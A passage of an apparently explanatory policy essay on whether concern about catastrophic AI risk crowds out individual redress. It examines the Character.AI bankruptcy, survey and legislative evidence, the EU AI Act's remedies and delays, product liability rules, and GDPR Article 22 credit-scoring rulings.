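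Claimants may also be unable to pursue the buyer. Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which would generally leave claimants with a share of the proceeds and no right to pursue the new owner (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). An earlier $10 million contract with the same buyer went further, requiring the court to find that the buyer was not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). The final terms may differ and still need the judge's approval. The hearing is due on 7 and 8 December (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not cover how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits.

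The Character.AI case supports part of the argument for prevention. A right to compensation can lose most of its value when people need it, and a rule that kept children off the service from the start would have worked regardless of the company's finances. But the case is a poor example of the $500 billion problem. Character.AI became unable to pay because it spent more than it earned, and a company in that position can fail to compensate even a few families. The deaths alleged in the lawsuits also fall far short of the state laws' definition of a catastrophe, so a frontier safety law would probably not have prevented them.

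The lawsuits may also have helped prevent harm. In autumn 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators were also pressing the company, so the change can't be credited to the lawsuits alone. But a plaintiff seeking compensation can also push a company to change its product, which counts against the view that redress only works after the harm is done.

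### Harms that no individual claim fits

Another objection to relying on individual rights does not depend on catastrophic risk. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Nathalie Smuha distinguishes harm to individuals and groups from "societal harm", which damages an interest that everyone shares, such as fair elections or the rule of law. She argues that societal harm is more than the sum of individual losses, so a law that relies only on individual claims will miss some of it.

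If every public square had facial recognition cameras, a man whom the police wrongly arrested because of them would have an individual claim. If the software misidentified one ethnic group more often than others, its members would share a grievance. But if the software worked perfectly and people stopped going to protests, no one would have suffered a wrong decision that a court could reverse, and many wouldn't know that the cameras had affected attendance. A court might well decide that each person's loss was too slight to support a claim, although the loss to democracy could be large.

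Smuha draws on environmental law, because a polluted river raises much the same difficulty. She recommends public impact assessments, independent monitoring, and rights to information and access to the courts that don't require proof of individual harm. These measures are partly risk regulation, but access to the courts is a right to bring a case. She accepts legal challenges but objects to making personal injury a condition for them.

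Individual rights are also hardest to enforce for people who have the least time and money. In *Testimony of A.F* (2025), A.F. told a Senate subcommittee that she was only the second person in the United States to bring a product liability suit against an AI company for endangering a child and the child's family. Families who sue may also have to wait to get into court. Mealey's reported in *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) that one child's claims against Character.AI in Texas were on hold until an arbitrator, a private decision-maker who replaces a judge, found that the arbitration clause did not cover them.

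The same inequality could affect the loan applicants. Suppose that half of the 10,000 people wrongly refused have the time and confidence to challenge a bank, and 40 percent of them appeal, while only 10 percent of the other half do. Even if every appeal succeeds, the bank corrects 2,000 decisions in the first group and 500 in the second. A rule requiring the developer to halve the tool's errors would spare about 2,500 people in each group, without any of them having to appeal.

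### The people whom prevention misses

That rule still leaves 5,000 people wrongly refused. If they can also appeal, at the same rates as before, the bank corrects 1,250 of those refusals. In this example, the rule prevents more wrongful refusals than appeals correct, but those 1,250 people still need a way to appeal.

Safety measures can fail in the catastrophic cases too. Most imaginable disasters would leave survivors, including people with injuries and families without an income, and they would need compensation from the developer, an insurer or a public fund. Since no serious regulator expects safety rules to work perfectly, legislatures have reason to arrange this compensation in advance.

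Whether prevention should come first depends largely on what "first" means. It has to come first in time, since a precaution taken after the disaster is useless, and the judgment-proof problem is a strong reason not to leave the largest dangers to lawsuits. Prevention may also deserve the first claim on scarce resources, such as the few government specialists who can test a frontier model. But those specialists would not otherwise be hearing loan appeals, and the bank would pay most of the cost of its own appeals office. Giving up applicants' right to challenge the bank would make a catastrophe less likely only if that concession let the legislature pass safety rules it could not otherwise have passed.

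## Whether talk of catastrophe reduces concern about present harms

In accusing AI executives of using talk of extinction as a distraction, AlgorithmWatch assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Survey experiments can test that assumption on the public. It is harder to find out whether legislators, editors and foundations lose interest in present harms, and the evidence about them is mostly counts.

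### Three experiments with headlines

The most direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, so the three studies had 10,800 participants.

Each study had four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Another read five about AI's present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone.

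Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. They came to think that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third study, they used all three measures.

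Reading headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. The table gives the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
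| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would probably pass the usual 5 percent test by chance.

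Six of the seven estimates are increases, including the only one that is clearly statistically significant. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, narrowly misses significance and is a fair concern, but it did not recur in the larger third study. The third study's estimate and unadjusted P-value of 0.45 imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small fall is still possible. If the true effect were halfway between the two studies' estimates, the headlines would lower the rating by about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be hard to call crowding out.

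Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. In the University of Zurich's article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more careful than the title, saying only that talking about the distant future does not automatically make people less alert to the problems AI causes now.

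Her caution is sensible, because reading five headlines is not much like following the news for years. By February 2024 even the control group had been exposed to almost a year of stories about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of reading a few more. They also did not test whether stories about extinction distract people from present harms by displacing coverage of those harms. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page may drop an investigation into benefits software, and its readers then never learn about the harm.

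Concern about present harms is also different from support for individual redress. Someone very worried about biased hiring software might want it audited and never think about appeals. Researchers could test support for redress more directly by asking people who had read about catastrophe whether a bank should have to reconsider a refused loan, and whether they would still want that if it meant fewer safety inspections.

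### Which messages move people to act

Campaigners want to know whether catastrophic risks or present harms are more likely to get people to sign a petition. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

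Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy organisations that want the public to demand rules on AI, including rules against catastrophe. They recommend starting with everyday harms, then building support for broader safety measures.

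This result measures mobilization, so it is not direct evidence for either side of the distraction debate. No participants read about extinction and then rated their concern about another issue. Because the method makes people choose between messages, one message can gain only if another loses, and the scores would look the same whether or not fear of extinction reduces other fears. At most, the test gives an indirect reason to doubt the distraction claim, because a message that so few people find compelling seems unlikely to draw the public away from other issues.

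Inequality, probably the closest of the six themes to a biased lending decision, also did poorly. Trippenbach and colleagues remark that stories of AI bias can seem as remote from daily life as extinction. Weapons of mass destruction did better than inequality. The state frontier laws are partly about such weapons, so the public's indifference to "existential risk" may not extend to the catastrophes those laws describe.

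### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Neither design measures what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts the experiments as evidence that talk of catastrophe does not distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open how such talk affects agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

In late 2023 a writer who works in AI governance posted an informal analysis of whether talk of catastrophe reduces concern about present harms. Interest in extinction risk from AI had jumped that spring, after an open letter called for a pause in AI development and leading researchers and executives signed a statement on extinction risk. The writer looked for signs that people working on present harms had lost influence, attention or funding, examining new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers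 and grants, and drawing a comparison with environmental campaigning.

The evidence mostly suggests that talk of catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms. A statistical model of Google searches estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 topics, critics and organisations. Ten of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The other four were slight decreases in searches for copyright and "AI ethics", and increases in searches for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Prominent critics of present harms gained Twitter followers faster than before. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years ($114,000 a year), and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years (about $443,000 a year).

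The evidence from policy was more mixed. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, but three of the four roundtables on risk at that autumn's AI summit in Britain dealt with subjects closely related to human extinction. The writer counted the summit as weak evidence of crowding out, since an international meeting has reason to concentrate on global dangers.

All of this evidence is observational. The search model controlled for general interest in AI, but its writer acknowledged that it probably left out other causes. Searches for algorithmic bias could have grown a lot but still less than they would have without the talk of extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that critics who blame extinction talk for hype and investment in AI also have trouble separating causes. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT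 caused the investment, which caused the fear.

The other indicators also have weaknesses. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so the grants of August 2023 may reflect decisions made before the spring. Critics can gain followers because they argue with people who fear extinction, which does not necessarily bring more attention to people harmed by software.

Later search data are consistent with this. Trippenbach and colleagues tracked Google searches until September 2025 and found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when the press reported the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them after years near zero. Two years of warnings about extinction had evidently not stopped the public from noticing a present harm. But search data are volatile, and a week of searches does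 not put lasting pressure on a legislature.

### What newsrooms and legislatures have dealt with

No published study seems to have followed a legislature, a group of newspapers or a set of funders over time to see whether attention to catastrophe displaced attention to present harms. The research from 2025 and 2026 looks at single points in time. It can show how much attention catastrophe gets, which limits how much attention to present harms it could have displaced.

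Existential risk gets a small share of news coverage of AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles on AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent of them and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 percent. The language model used to sort the articles made a fair number of mistakes, though probably not enough to reverse a gap that wide. Because each percentage covers almost three years, we can't tell from them whether stories about bias became rarer after the spring of 2023.

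Congress has paid little attention to harms of any kind. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI-related measures that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from annual defence bills, and the measures typically ordered studies or supported research. Existential risk didn't dominate the Senate's discussions. *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, a commentary by a writer who takes that risk seriously, complains that the Senate gave it at most part of the last two of its nine AI forums.

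Promises about AI's benefits and the race with China may have done more than talk of catastrophe to draw attention away from present harms. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 at which most witnesses came from the technology industry. Senators repeated the witnesses' promises about curing cancer and stopping climate change, often without the original qualifications. They also accepted that AI was inevitable and that America had to lead. Leach argues that these beliefs made present harms seem worth tolerating. By mid-2025, the race with China was the dominant concern about AI in Congress, according to *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

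That may have changed in 2026. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a Congress preoccupied with attacks by AI systems. It also relays a report that OpenAI urged congressional offices in September to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". Concern about large-scale danger is more likely to displace other AI business in Congress now than in the years the earlier counts cover.

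State legislatures have spread their attention more widely. *The State of State AI 2025* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) sorts 210 bills by subject. Automated decisions and high-risk AI account for 11.7 percent and employment for 9.6 percent, compared with 5.4 percent for AI safety and 2.9 percent for frontier or foundation models. Chatbots were the most popular subject in 2026, with close to 100 bills in 34 states, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups. If another subject drew legislators' attention away from loan refusals that year, it was more likely chatbots than extinction risk, and the harms from chatbots are also present harms.

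Introducing a bill takes little effort, so these counts are weak evidence of what legislators took seriously. The reports of state AI committees are somewhat better evidence, because they record what legislators and officials learned and recommended. For *Regulating AI* (2026), Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues read all 18 reports they could find, most from 2023 to 2025. Eleven mentioned unfair discrimination, three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none mentioned AI pursuing goals of its own.

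Migineishvili and colleagues found that those committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and usually recommended addressing bias by assessing the model's risks. Other common recommendations included AI literacy, public consultation, privacy, human oversight and transparency. Some of these could help a rejected loan applicant, but a right to appeal was not among the main recommendations. Fear of catastrophe is a poor explanation for this, since most of the reports did not mention catastrophe.

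## What the EU AI Act gives regulators and what it gives affected people

The EU AI Act is a better test of whether catastrophic-risk framing crowds out individual redress than counts of bills and committee reports, which are a rough guide to what legislators care about. The Act covers both the large-scale dangers of powerful models and the software that helps decide who gets a loan. The EU institutions also published their drafts, so anyone can check whether remedies for individuals shrank as the rules on powerful models grew.

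### What the AI Office can require of a developer

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model passing the 10^25-operation threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, but the Commission decides. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's articles on these models as they now stand.

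Article 55 gives developers of systemic-risk models four extra duties. They must test their models, including by having people try to elicit harmful behavior; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents; and protect their models from cyberattack. Serious incidents include events short of a catastrophe, such as a single death or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

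The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises these duties. It can demand documents, test the model itself and ask for the source code. If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or recall it. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

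Members of the public have almost no role in enforcing the Act against model developers. Article 89 lets "downstream providers", the companies that build products on a model, complain to the AI Office about its developer. Anyone else would probably have to complain to a national authority and hope that it asked the Commission to act.

### Following a refused loan through the Act

Credit scoring is one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, so the 10,000 wrongly refused applicants should be among the people the Act helps most. The table compares one applicant's position with the AI Office's. It assumes that the whole Act already applies, although some parts don't yet.

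| Step | AI Office and a systemic-risk model | Applicant and a credit-scoring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a claim | The developer notifies the Commission and reports incidents (Articles 52 and 55) | The bank tells her it used the tool (Article 26) |
| Finding the right body | The Commission has sole power to enforce (Article 88) | She can complain to a market surveillance authority (Article 85) |
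| Obtaining evidence | Documents, tests and source code (Articles 91 and 92) | An explanation from the bank (Article 86); public bodies can see documents (Article 77) |
| Receiving a decision | Risk reduction, restriction, recall or a fine (Articles 93 and 101) | No right to a new decision or to compensation |

The bank's notice helps by giving the applicant a reason to ask whether the software made a mistake, though it doesn't contain the answer.

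She then has to find the right authority. A market surveillance authority is a national body that checks whether products on sale comply with the law. For a bank's credit tool, it is normally the financial supervisor. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that both people and organisations can complain without showing a specific interest, so a charity could also complain.

Suppose a developer builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model and sells it to an employer. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, the AI Office alone supervises the developer, while national authorities still supervise the employer. The AI Office can act on a complaint from the public, but a job applicant may not know whether the developer or the employer was at fault, and therefore where to complain.

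Article 86 helps affected people get evidence by requiring the bank to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, and the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* describes them as based "mainly" on it. So a bank can't avoid this duty just by having an employee sign the refusal, though it might argue that the tool played only a small part.

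An explanation might tell the applicant that her short employment history lowered her score. It probably won't tell her how the tool treated people with similar finances, which she would need to know to prove discrimination. Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documents that companies keep under the Act if they need them for their work. Under this summer's amendment, they must ask the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the company where necessary. The bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask the company directly. But the applicant can't compel an equality body to take up her case, and Article 77 doesn't entitle her to see what it finds.

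The authority must take her complaint into account in its market surveillance, but even if her evidence is good, Article 85 doesn't require it to rule on her loan or reply by a set date. If the bank ignores her request for an explanation, the authority may be able to penalise it. If the bank explains the refusal clearly and stands by it, Article 86 gives her no further rights. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) likewise finds Article 86 weakest on enforceability and accountability.

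National authorities and companies under investigation get firmer procedural rights. When a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate a system that the Office supervises, the Office must say within four months whether it will. A company under investigation can see the preliminary findings and much of the file, and can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Any fine it pays goes into the EU budget.

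The applicants may do better with a collective claim. Article 110 of the Act (Council of the EU, 2024) adds it to the EU's Representative Actions Directive, which lets approved bodies, such as consumer associations, sue on behalf of many consumers. A court can order a company to stop an infringement, and can award compensation where EU or national law provides for it. This suits 10,000 borrowers who have each lost $2,000. However, the directive protects consumers, so it is much less useful to people who apply for jobs or benefits. The association must also show that the bank or the developer broke the law, but a tool could meet every requirement in the Act and still wrongly refuse 1 percent of applicants.

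The Act apparently relies on other laws to provide remedies. Recital 170 states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people harmed by AI systems. Whether that is true for someone refused a loan depends largely on discrimination law and on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions.

### How the remedies got into the Act

AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) notes that the Commission's proposal of April 2021 gave affected people no individual rights or remedies. The proposal also had no separate rules for general-purpose models and no systemic-risk class, so rules on powerful models can't have displaced remedies from the first draft. Remedies were more likely missing because the Commission had modelled the proposal on product safety law, in which manufacturers answer to inspectors and injured people sue under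 separate liability rules.

Both sides of the Act then expanded at the same time. In December 2022 the Council, which represents national governments, proposed a right to complain and some provisional rules for general-purpose AI. Parliament went much further on both in June 2023. Its amendments required every developer of a "foundation model" (its term for a large general-purpose model) to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. In the same vote, Parliament added a right to an explanation, representative actions, and a stronger right to complain.

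The final Act contains only part of the stronger right in Parliament's text. Under that text, the authority had to tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their case, and they could go to court if it failed to handle the complaint or left them without news for three months. Parliament's right to an explanation covered the input data and was available to people who thought a decision had harmed their "socio-economic well-being", a ground that would have suited a refused borrower very well. Negotiators removed all of these details, although they opened complaints to people with no personal stake.

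Negotiators agreed on the systemic-risk class and its 10^25 threshold in the same talks, in December 2023. This stage of the Act's history looks most like crowding out. But Parliament's rules on models were weakened too. Parliament's version would have applied a duty to reduce risks to every foundation model, while the final duty to reduce systemic risks applies only to the most capable. That November, France, Germany and Italy had argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models. If governments wanted a lighter law in general, that would explain both losses.

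No published draft or recital links the dropped remedies to the new class of powerful models. According to recital 170, other laws already provided remedies. Negotiators met in private, so they may have traded one for the other, but nobody seems to have produced evidence that they did. The final Act has more remedies and more rules on powerful models than the 2021 proposal did.

There is better evidence of crowding out in the code of practice that experts drafted for the AI Office to help developers comply. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final code of July 2025 names only four risks that every company signing the safety chapter must assess: biological, chemical and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Companies largely decide whether to assess discrimination too. Here catastrophic risks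 did take priority over an everyday harm. The change reduced the attention that developers' risk assessments give to people refused loans, but it took no remedy away from them.

### Sixteen more months for high-risk systems

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

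| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Complaints and explanations (Articles 85 and 86) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Representative actions (Article 110) | 2 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Duties on high-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
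| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

Developers that released a general-purpose model before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the Act, and the omnibus did not change that date either.

The official reason for the delay, given in recital 40 of the omnibus (EUR-Lex), is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and that keeping the old date was expected to raise costs unjustifiably. The European Commission had at first wanted the duties to begin once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the delay capped at 16 months for Annex III uses. The final law instead sets a fixed delay of the full 16 months for those uses.

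The omnibus delayed the rules on loans and jobs but not the rules on powerful models. A critic of catastrophic-risk law would predict this result, but none of the 47 recitals gives systemic risk as a reason for the delay. The model duties had already applied for almost a year when the omnibus passed, and the code of practice for them was finished. They also affect a few large developers, whereas the high-risk duties affect banks, employers and public offices in 27 countries.

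Official reasons can leave out political ones, and businesses had pressed hard for more time. The omnibus also softened the duty to train staff about AI and simplified some registration, so a general wish to lighten the law explains more of its changes than fear of catastrophe does. The new ban on sexual images fits neither explanation well, because it adds a rule and protects individuals from a harm that is already widespread.

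The readiness argument is also weaker for redress than for product safety. A developer may well need a technical standard to know how accurate a hiring tool must be, but a bank can tell an applicant that software scored her without one. The legislators could have kept the original date for the duty to notify people, but they postponed it with everything else in the same part of the Act.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

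Formally, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The consolidated text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets that as the general starting date, and the exceptions it lists do not include Chapter IX, which contains Articles 85 and 86. The wording in the European Commission's *Article 86* is also the same as in 2024.

Article 86 very probably has no practical effect yet. It covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". Article 6 classifies the listed systems as high-risk, but it doesn't apply to them until 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank can say that its credit tool is not legally a high-risk system. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which includes credit scoring. That argument is reasonable, but Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose little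 risk, which suggests that being on the list was not meant to be enough to make a system high-risk.

She would also have to overcome Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. For high-risk systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules begin on 2 December 2027, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. The Act counts organisations that use a system, such as the bank, as operators. Every credit tool in use today reached the market before that date, so on this reading Article 86 can't bind the bank before then, even if she is right about Annex III.

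Article 111 could matter long after the delay ends. If the bank keeps the same tool without significant changes, it might not owe anyone an explanation under Article 86 in 2028 or 2030 either. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A court could read Article 111 more narrowly, because the related recital deals mainly with selling further units of an existing system without new certification, and because "the date of application of Chapter III" is imprecise when the chapter's sections start to apply on different dates. But the right to an explanation is weak if a claimant needs a court to settle both points before she can use it.

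None of the omnibus's recitals mentions the right to an explanation, so the legislators may not have noticed how the delay would affect it. The delay could easily confuse the public too. *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), which the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for the Austrian social ministry, explained Article 86 and included an information sheet for consumers. A borrower who relied on the original date would have expected to be able to use the right this August.

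Article 85 is more useful for now, because people can already complain about breaches of the rules that apply. An employee whose employer uses software to read emotions at work can complain, because the Act has banned this since February 2025, except for medical and safety reasons. Someone refused a loan can also complain, but so far the bank has few duties under the Act that it could breach.

### Liability for the harm itself

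The Commission had planned to deal with compensation in other laws. Its proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants obtain evidence and prove causation. Courts would have presumed causation only if the claimant first showed that the company's breach had probably influenced the system's output, and the company could still have tried to disprove the link.

The directive would have helped the loan applicant only moderately. She would still have had to prove that the refusal caused her loss. The directive also relied on national rules about which losses a careless company must pay for, and some countries, including Germany, are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses outside a contract. The disclosure rules would probably have helped her more, because the bank and the developer hold nearly all the evidence.

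The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme, which focused largely on simplification, that it would withdraw the directive. Axel Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected. The Commission did not cite systemic risk in its official explanation, and the AI Act's rules on systemic risk had by then been law for half a year. The withdrawal, like the omnibus, seems to reflect a general retreat from regulation more than a focus on catastrophic risk.

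The companion proposal did become law as the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. A court can also presume a defect or its link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. People injured by a product thus get much of the help with evidence that the AI Liability Directive would have given to a wider group.

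The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, so families like those who sued Character.AI might be able to use it. It also covers property damage and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. Claimants can recover financial losses that result from these harms, such as wages lost after an injury.

A wrongful refusal of credit is different, because the borrower usually loses only money or an opportunity. Under the directive's recitals, purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. A borrower who developed diagnosed depression after the refusal might claim for that, but she would have to show that a defect in the scoring tool caused it, and she would probably fail. She would also have to claim against the tool's manufacturer, which would be the bank only if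 the bank had built the tool.

This limit has little to do with catastrophe. A person injured by a faulty AI product can sue under the directive, but 10,000 borrowers who together lose $20 million can't. The borrowers can still rely on the GDPR or discrimination law, because the directive doesn't affect claims under other laws.

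## What GDPR Article 22 has delivered in court

A borrower who gets little help from the AI Act or the new product liability rules can turn to the GDPR, an older EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes on its own. People have used it against credit agencies and ride-hailing companies and have mostly won explanations, though some drivers also won money or a court order to restore their accounts.

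### From a refusal to a human reviewer

Suppose a bank's software refuses one of the 10,000 applicants and no employee looks at her file. Article 22 covers the refusal if it is a decision about her, is based solely on automated processing, and has a legal effect on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The last condition would exclude a film recommendation, but a credit refusal easily meets it, since the GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

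The bank may then rely on the software alone only if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it and protects her interests, or she has explicitly consented. According to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's highest court treats this rule as a prohibition in principle, so it protects her even if she never invokes it.

If the bank relies on the contract or on her consent, she can still demand human intervention from the bank, state her view, and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions has to contain safeguards of its own. None of this obliges the bank to lend. Kaminski and Urban would call Article 22 a right to a procedure. Her grounds for winning have to come from somewhere else, such as discrimination law or the GDPR's separate right to have inaccurate data corrected.

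She can get evidence under Article 15(1)(h), which entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision and about its consequences. The bank normally has a month to reply. If it refuses, she can complain to a data protection authority or sue, and Article 82 entitles her to compensation for damage, including distress, caused by a breach of the GDPR. On paper, the GDPR gives her something at each of the four steps of redress, which the AI Act does not.

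### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) did not rule on Article 22 until more than five years after the GDPR began to apply. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, identifies that ruling as *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency.

A lender had refused a loan to OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had only supplied a number, and that the lender had made the decision. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse did not order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ sued.

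The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA had argued that only the lender made a decision. Under that reading, OQ could not have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have owed one and the lender didn't know how the score worked.

The holding depends on how lenders use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description, in which lenders refused applicants with an insufficient score "in almost all cases". If a lender treats the score as one factor among several, Article 22 might therefore apply to neither the lender nor the agency.

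The ruling did not get OQ a loan. The law firm Michalsons explains that the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring. The Wiesbaden court had asked its questions in October 2021, and the CJEU answered them in December 2023. The ruling probably helped other people more, because it applies to anyone whose loan depends mainly on an agency's score.

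### An explanation for a €10 phone contract

According to an opinion published by the CJEU, a mobile phone operator refused CK, a customer in Austria, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

Before the case reached the CJEU, CK had already won an Austrian court order requiring the agency to disclose meaningful information about the assessment. According to the CJEU judgment, CK's dispute was with Vienna's city council, which had declined to enforce the order because it thought the agency had disclosed enough.

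The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, states that the explanation must let the person "understand and challenge the automated decision". The agency therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and explain which of the person's data it used and how. A complicated formula is not enough, nor is a list of every step in the calculation. Showing how different data would have changed the result can be enough. For example, a bank might tell our loan applicant that the software would have approved her if she had spent another year in her current job. She could check this against her records and dispute it.

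The agency also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU accepted that secrecy can limit the right to an explanation, but it did not let the agency decide this alone. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. This rule would have left the Houston teachers better placed, since their employer's supplier refused to open its rating program. But a judge can still decide that the claimant may not see everything.

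CK still won just an explanation, and the contract would have cost her only €240 over two years. Few people would go to court over that, and fewer would continue after a first court order in their favour produced no useful answer.

### What counts as human review

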